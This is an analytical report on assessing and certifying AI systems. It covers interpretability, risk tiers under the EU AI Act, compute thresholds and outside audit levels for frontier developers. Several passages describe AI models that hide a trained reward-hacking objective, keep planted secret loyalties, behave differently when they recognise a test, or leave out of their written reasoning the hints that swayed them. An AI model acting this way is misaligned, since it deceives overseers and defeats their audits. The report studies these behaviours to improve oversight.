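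A standard could already include the inexpensive check used in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and drew the explanation maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same map, so their maps depended mainly on the image and gave little information about the network. Makers should not be able to sell such maps as explanations. Failing this check is a good reason to reject a map, though passing it does not guarantee that the map is faithful.

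The ISO/IEC draft of TS 6254 includes a measure that could support a threshold. It defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is simple to calculate but also easy to abuse. If the X-ray tool reports ten collapsed lungs in 2,000 images, the explanation "it always answers healthy" matches 99.5% of its decisions. A pass mark would therefore have to apply separately to the images that the tool marks as sick.

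Language models give their reasons in words, so testers need a different method for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, and the same method could score them. But it covers only influences that the tester has planted, so a high score would not show whether a model also mentions influences that nobody thought of.

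### What studies of model internals have found

Researchers who study internals try to explain the network's own calculations, often by looking for patterns in its activity that correspond to concepts, such as a city or a request for help with a crime. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into thousands of "features", few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then suppress or strengthen it and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. If it does, they have evidence that the feature affects the output in the cases they tested.

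Benchmarks from 2025 gave these tools mixed results. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller et al., 2025) tested, among other things, how well methods find where a network stores a particular intermediate result. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's raw neurons. The best method was supervised, meaning that researchers specify in advance what they are looking for, but auditors often want to find faults that nobody has described yet. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, and that ordinary prompting was the best way to steer a model's output. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work on addition is among the most detailed in the field, reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

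Audits are a more direct test of practical value. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during its training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Four teams are too few to measure reliably how much that access helps. The experiment also cannot separate the value of studying the model's internals from the value of searching its training data, which may have mattered as much.

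*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives less support to internal methods. It tested an automated investigator on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. The investigator performed best with tools that only send prompts to the model. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that did well when tested on their own did not make the investigator more successful.

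Collections like this could eventually supply the known detection rate that a standard needs, but they would have to be much larger. Even if a method found the planted behaviour in all 56 models, it could still miss up to about 5% of similar cases, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. If models with the same behaviour count as a single test, only 14 independent tests remain, and the limit rises to about 19%. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop by accident during training.

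The best argument for internal methods is that models can recognise tests and behave differently during them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. According to the model's system card, some kinds of misbehaviour then became more frequent. Prompts alone could not have provided that evidence. The result does not establish how the model would behave in ordinary use, since suppressing a pattern may have other effects, but it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less.

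### Whether the top tier should require interpretability

Supporters of a strict requirement argue that nobody should rely on a system for grave decisions without understanding it. Rudin makes the case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She cites a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool used in American courts. Her argument is persuasive for decisions based on tables of data, including many hiring systems. The people affected by such decisions also have a particular claim to reasons, and the AI Act gives many of them a right to an explanation. Simple models are rarely as good for images and language, so the requirement could make patients' diagnoses less accurate.

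A strict interpretability requirement for the most capable general-purpose models would currently either ban them all or reward companies for how good their diagrams look. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability research, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a mandate premature in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) because it is not clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred a duty to disclose how they use interpretability. Anthropic has a stake in the question because any mandate would apply to it, but the benchmark results support his argument.

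Those who would accept behavioural evidence point to medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London argues that doctors often use treatments whose mechanism they do not understand, because careful trials support them. The chest-drain case supports this view. Testing the network on patients with and without drains revealed the fault and measured its size, without anyone having to understand how the network worked. A coloured map might have raised the suspicion sooner, but it could not have shown how many patients the fault affected. For the X-ray tool, behavioural tests on well-chosen groups of patients should therefore be compulsory, while explanations should be optional. Any explanations the maker offers should have to pass a published test of faithfulness, because a radiologist may trust a wrong diagnosis more when a convincing map comes with it.

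The medical comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model. Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, and its users are not a defined group like the patients in a trial. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to be reliable alone, and that developers should use both as separate layers of defence. This is the most sensible reading of the evidence, but a laboratory cannot yet test compliance with a requirement to use both.

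A standard can require developers to give outside researchers access to their models. An assessor can verify whether a qualified team received the model's parameters or a secure way to study its activity, how long it had, and whether it could publish its findings. The rule does not depend on any one method, so it would still apply as the science changes. ISO/IEC 12792 already provides a place to state what access exists, but stating this does not grant access. The main drawbacks are the risk that someone steals the model and the work of supervising visitors. Developers could also choose friendly researchers unless a public body chose them. The access auditors need for a certificate is a separate matter, since researchers can produce useful knowledge without deciding whether a model passes.

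For the top tier, the strongest requirement a standard could enforce today is an access rule combined with Amodei's duty of disclosure. The disclosure should include failed searches and the method's detection rate on models with planted faults, because "we found no hidden objective" means little without that rate. If detection rates become high and stay high on faults the method's inventors did not plant, standards writers can base a pass mark on those rates.

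## Sorting systems into tiers by risk

A rule that gives researchers access to the most dangerous models works only once somebody has decided which models those are. The designers of a tiered scheme must classify each system by the harm it could do and decide how strictly to check each class. They can get one decision right and the other wrong. Legislators may recognise that hiring software can do serious harm but still let its maker check it alone. Or they may require a strict outside assessment for a class that leaves out the most dangerous products.

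### Use, capability and computing power

Regulators can sort systems by what people will use them for, what the systems can do, or how much computation went into training them.

Sorting by use suits products with one job. An X-ray tool and an app that sorts holiday photos may contain similar neural networks, but only the X-ray tool can delay a patient's treatment. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on the "intended purpose", which in the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers therefore influence their product's risk class by how they describe it. But a provider that advertises software for hiring cannot easily rule out that use in the manual, because the advertisement counts too.

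Use is a poor guide to the risk a general-purpose model poses. Capability is a better one, and the EU's code of practice bases its tiers on it. But a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, and tests can miss some of them.

Developers can estimate training compute in advance. For language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments needs about 10²⁶ operations. The figure is easy to compare with a limit, but it does not reveal what the model can do or who will use it.

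Whatever the measure, sorting, like medical screening, will flag some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that a rule catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. The rule would send 235 systems to strict assessment, 190 of them harmless, and would miss five dangerous ones.

### The classes in the EU AI Act

The Act has four classes:

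- **Prohibited practices**, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- **High-risk systems**, which must meet the requirements on risk management, data, robustness and so on. Some are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws regulate. The others appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.
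- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots, which must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine.
- **All other systems**, for which the Act has almost no requirements.

General-purpose models have separate rules, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a capability test to the prohibited practices. They ban AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling such a system applies if this is its intended purpose. It also applies, whatever purpose the provider states, if the system's design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not added reasonable safeguards.

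The amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component". Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would still count, but one that only predicts waiting times would not.

### An exemption that providers claim for themselves

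A system in one of the Annex III areas is not always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
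- It only prepares for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or behaviour.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies and needs no approval before selling the system, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems, though the final amendments kept it. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they would have trouble finding exempt systems without the register.

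### Three products under the Act

Article 43 of the Act sets out who carries out the assessment. The table applies it to three products.

| Product | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool | Device law requires an outside assessment | A notified body, as part of the device assessment |
| Hiring tool that ranks applicants | Annex III lists recruitment | The provider |
| Face recognition that searches camera footage for people | Annex III lists remote biometric identification | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards used |

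The **X-ray tool's** risk class depends on another law. An AI product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it falls under one of the listed product laws and that law requires an outside assessment. Under the amendments, an assessment required only for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not count. The company may know its class without yet knowing all its duties, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that providers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

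Some product laws, such as the EU's toy safety directive, let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The EU now allows this for products with high-risk AI only if the maker has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. Applying EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers quality management, which is in a different part of the Act from those requirements.

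The provider of the hiring tool checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the product complies. If the tool only converted CVs to a common format, the provider could probably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A tool that summarises CVs is harder to classify. A neutral summary may be preparatory work, but a summary that calls an applicant "a weak communicator" evaluates a person and is probably profiling.

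The risk tier of a **face recognition system** depends on how people use it. A phone that compares its owner's face with one stored image performs verification, which is not on the high-risk list. Software that identifies people from camera footage without their active involvement is high-risk. The Act prohibits police from using such software live in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

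Providers of high-risk identification systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, or a public supervisory authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. If the standard on robustness is still missing in December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin, self-assessment will probably not be available. Once the standards are complete, a provider that fully applies them could assess the same software itself. The strictness of the check therefore depends partly on a standards committee's progress, which is unrelated to the software's risk.

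Under the amendments, if one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the European AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. The Office must have notified bodies carry it out. The rule excludes regulated products such as medical devices.

A hiring tool faces a lighter check than face recognition, although both belong to the same class. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should be limited at first because certifiers have experience mainly with product safety. This is a reasonable argument for a transition, but it concerns the supply of assessors, not the danger to applicants. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas without a new law. It should consider hiring tools first, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software made a mistake.

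### When companies cannot tell their class

appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies use AI, examined 106 business systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could thus have been anywhere between 18% and 58%. The Commission had expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Many unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

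The sample does not represent the whole market, and the researchers worked from a draft of the Act. The final text is clearer in places, and the amended definition of a safety component should settle some disputes about products. But Article 6(3) adds a judgement about whether a system "materially" influences a decision. Companies will probably put doubtful cases in the lower class because it saves them money. Regulators could counter this by giving companies binding answers in advance, as many tax authorities do, and publishing them without the companies' names.

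### Tiers defined by a failure rate

Engineers in other fields use numbered tiers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, defines four "safety integrity levels" (SILs). Each level applies to a single safety function rather than a whole machine. For example, a robot's emergency stop may need SIL 3 even if the program that plans the robot's work needs no SIL.

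The standard distinguishes functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, from those that operate often or all the time. The last column below, which is not part of the standard, shows how many hours of testing without a dangerous failure would establish, with 95% confidence, that a continuous function meets the upper limit of its level.

| Level | Chance that an occasional function fails when needed | Dangerous failures of a continuous function | Failure-free test hours |
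|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |

Engineers derive the level from the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank reaches a dangerous level once every five years, and the operator accepts a burst at most once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in 2,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. Someone still has to decide that one burst in 10,000 years is acceptable, but others can see and challenge that decision. The AI Act does not set an acceptable frequency of harm for its high-risk class.

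### Why testing cannot reach the higher levels

SIL 3 requires a continuous function to have less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone takes about 30 million hours without such a failure, or more than 3,400 years on one machine. A thousand identical machines could finish in about three and a half years, but only if test conditions matched actual use. The software would also have to stay unchanged throughout, so a company that updates it every month could never complete the test.

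Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is about 50%. A long failure-free test therefore supports a much weaker prediction than most people would expect.

For the higher levels, IEC 61508 also relies on evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. It recommends particular software methods at each level and requires assessors to be more independent as the level rises. This approach only works if engineers can trace a requirement through the design to the finished program, which they cannot do for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a means of correcting faults, and does not recommend it for that purpose at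 SIL 2 or above.

ISO and IEC began to address this problem in a technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for the gap.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

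A separate scale describes how much influence the AI has, from making decisions within the safety function to being unable to affect it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is meant to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and examples. A small network with few inputs might belong to Class II, because engineers can prove some of its properties. A large language model that controls a safety function would probably belong to Class III today.

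Designers can often avoid the problem by limiting what the AI can do. Suppose an AI program steers a robot arm and makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours. A simple conventional program watches the arm and stops it near a person, failing once in 2,000 such cases. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is

1/10,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/20,000,000 per hour,

which is within SIL 3. Testing the AI program to its own, much lower standard takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten robots could complete in four months. Engineers can examine the conventional program by established methods.

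This solution requires a simple rule for recognising danger, such as "Stop when a person is within one metre". Nobody can write such a rule for a collapsed lung that the X-ray tool has missed. A radiologist can act as the second check, but one who has come to trust the software will miss some of the same cases, so multiplying the two error rates would underestimate how often both fail.

### Compute thresholds after Anthropic's disclosure

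Two legal thresholds have become the main reference points for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that this figure includes the later stages of training and sees it as bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*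 (IT之家, 2026).

A law that relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. According to McCandlish, an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that threshold. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it, so it has some use, but a developer with efficient methods can stay below it without trying to avoid regulation.

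When Anthropic backed SB 53, it supported a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, which makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

The lower limit would soon run into the same problem. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ after

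ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

If the factor is six, this takes about 15 months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would also cover older, weaker designs that use compute less efficiently.

Regulators also depend on developers for compute figures. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But the underlying database had no figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. A law that sets a compute threshold therefore needs to require developers to report their compute and penalize false reports.

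The EU's rule is more robust than a fixed cut-off because it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit if its capabilities justify it. Compute is useful for deciding which developers must report and test their models early, but the test results should then determine the tier.

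Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a "perplexity" of e², or about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely fragments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and that no company cross a limit until it has made enough progress in understanding and monitoring its models.

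A loss threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. Loss might be a good early warning, but it cannot replace tests of the finished model.

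### Government approval as the top tier

In the strictest tier, a developer needs government approval before releasing a model. Medicines and aircraft have long needed such approval. A similar practice has emerged for AI in the United States, though no law requires it.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both until July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that companies need a more stable system of regulation.

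By October the administration had not published the framework, and according to Conner it was unclear which models the framework covered. So developers could not be sure whether their model belonged to the top tier or what evidence would secure its release. Without published criteria, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it contains the framework of a workable system but regrets that it is not mandatory. A law with published criteria could answer both objections by binding companies and limiting officials' discretion.

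Members of Congress have proposed three such laws, none of which had passed by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
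|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a traditional licence, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would go further by also having evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. A model that writes most of a company's code could do damage long before its public release. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect stop a company from fully automating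 that research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. Companies may release several generations of models in those 18 months, but the regulator would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. Without agreed risk limits, officials would at first have to judge each developer's written argument, and the power to refuse approval would not make that judgement easier.

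### Advice for designers of new schemes

Private certifiers, and governments without an AI law, have to design their own tiers. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is writing guidance for them, ISO/IEC 42007. ISO lists it as a draft international standard in the enquiry phase, and the German public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

ISO/IEC's early draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) advises the "scheme owner", the body that sets the rules, to base its main choices on risk, including which AI systems to cover, which properties to assess, what to require and how to check it. The draft lists 25 possible properties, from accuracy to verifiability, but the drafters expected a scheme to select only a few at first. They also noted that a property would probably have to be dropped if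 nobody could turn it into a requirement that an assessor can check.

A scheme owner can then define several levels of assessment, depending on the risk and the consequences of a product not meeting the requirements. The draft cites the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for IT security, as an example. It also warns against schemes so complex that they cost a great deal and add little, and suggests looking for an existing scheme before starting a new one.

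The draft allows a scheme owner to consider, when setting the levels, whether a company already runs a recognised management system. Some of the experts who drafted it thought that certifying the product and the management system together would give the strongest assurance. Others objected that a company sets its own objectives under such a system, and that these may fall short of what others expect. The objection is sound for the higher tiers, where a good management system should at most justify fewer repeat visits by an assessor.

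The guidance is not binding, and the 2024 draft does not set the number of levels or the boundaries between them. Two schemes could both follow it even if "level 2" meant a document review in one and independent testing in the other. Buyers could compare certificates from the two schemes only if each certificate stated why the product was in that level and what the assessor did to check it.

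## How deeply assessors look at each level of assurance

Two makers of X-ray software may hold certificates against the same standard after very different assessments. One assessor spent two days reading the maker's test reports, while the other repeated the tests on new images and asked the engineers about trials that had gone badly. The assurance level, meaning how much confidence a check gives, is much higher in the second case.

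Suppose 200 of 1,000 tools miss too many collapsed lungs. Suppose also that reading documents exposes 30% of these faulty tools, testing exposes 90%, and neither check rejects a good tool. Assessors who read documents would certify 940 tools, of which 140 (about 15%) are faulty. Assessors who test the tools would certify 820, of which 20 (about 2%) are faulty.

### A maker that checks its own system

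Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has published an AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that a maker can use to check its own system. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor collects test results and documents to argue that the system meets it.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalogue to facial emotion recognition software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Nobody was developing the original program any more, so the researchers rebuilt it, looked for faults, trained a better version and assessed that. They covered only reliability and fairness, and did not have time for other subjects that carried the same medium risk.

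Testing revealed a problem that the documentation had hidden. The rebuilt program was right about 54% of the time, which looked acceptable for a choice between four emotions. But its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely more than the 25% it would have if it considered all four equally likely. Entropy measures how evenly a program spreads its probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

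where each p is the probability of one emotion. H reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.386, when all four are equal. The program's value was 1.38, so it hardly preferred the answer it gave. A reviewer who read only the accuracy figures could not have noticed this.

The original images also had no information on people's gender, race or age, so the researchers had to estimate these characteristics with another program before they could test for fairness. Their fairness results therefore depend partly on that program's guesses.

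The improved version was right 68% of the time, with a confidence of 79% and an entropy of 0.53. The researchers concluded that it met the criteria for both reliability and fairness. An independent assessor would probably have questioned that conclusion more closely. The minimum acceptable accuracy was 60%, but the improved version reached only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more training images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They also treated the higher confidence as an improvement, although a program that is 79% confident and right 68% of the time is overconfident. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from easier images, because the researchers tested the two versions on different collections.

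The result has no legal force. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, and completing it is not one of the AI Act's assessment procedures. Emotion recognition falls under the same rule on notified bodies as face recognition. Autischer and colleagues recommend the catalogue as preparation for a formal assessment. That seems right, since using it led them to run tests that the earlier documentation had left out.

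### Four levels for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the demand for them.

The proposal starts from the observation that an auditor can be right about a model and still be wrong about the company. For example:

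- The public chatbot is safe, but staff use another model that has fewer restrictions.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but causes harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps.
- The public service is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a badly protected research server and run it without safeguards.

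An auditor needs more time and access to rule out each of these errors. The levels differ as follows:

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | Taken on trust | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a little internal information | Most of what the company states | None that is deliberate and competent |
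| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | Parts of the models' internals, internal safety arguments, samples of logs, interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Favourable results picked from a larger set; policies that staff ignore |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
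| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

At **AAL-1**, the auditor mainly uses the model through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did similar work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It had API access for ten business days and ran a few tests (METR, 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one staff member available for an interview.

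In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test an earlier model, Mythos 5, but could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from those tasks alone. An AAL-1 auditor can honestly report finding no evidence of a dangerous capability, but a more skilled attempt might find some.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. Sampling is good at exposing widespread sloppiness. If a company has misreported one test in five, an auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random will find at least one false report with a probability of

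1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

If the company has misreported only one test in fifty, the probability that the auditor's sample of 20 includes a misreported test falls to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. It falls to zero if the company leaves the false reports off the list the auditor chooses from. AAL-2 can therefore expose negligence but not a determined effort to hide something.

At **AAL-3**, the auditor may examine any system or decision and no longer depends on the company for a list of what exists. One important method is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the capacity of the company's chips with the work the company has declared. Suppose the chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in three months and the company can explain 8 × 10²⁶. The remaining 2 × 10²⁶ would be enough to train two models at California's threshold of 10²⁶. But if the records are accurate only to within 5% of total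 capacity, a secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, could fall within the margin of error.

**AAL-4** is meant to close such gaps even if the company, or a government behind it, is trying hard to cheat. It is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think a future agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need audits of this kind. Chips would have to produce proof of which software they had run. Inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for reporting secret computing.

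### Why the upper levels have to wait

Much of the technology for the two upper levels does not yet exist in usable form. AAL-3 requires reliable compute accounting, ways to prove how a company trained a model, and thorough research into the internals of every important model. AAL-4 adds secure hardware checks across entire data centres. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-3 looks optimistic because current interpretability tools often fail to beat simpler methods.

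They therefore recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated it would be feasible by mid-2026, provided companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

The paper recommends higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and few companies have stronger incentives than those competing to build the best model. Yet the two levels available for them depend on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. The recommendation reflects what is possible more than what the risk would justify. It is still better than waiting for AAL-3, because AAL-2 can catch the many failures that come from carelessness. But a government should not treat a good AAL-2 result as proof that a company has no secret projects.

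### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the best public examples of how access affects an outside judgement. In August 2026, Anthropic published a new assessment of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and others are about safeguards that would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

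Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If that is correct, the risk will grow as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

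The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review does not fit neatly into any of the four levels. METR read a confidential safety argument, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but had to trust the facts in it, as at AAL-1. A year earlier, METR had interviewed staff and received written answers and an unredacted draft, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The depth of each review depended on what the company and the evaluator had agreed, and no rule set a minimum.

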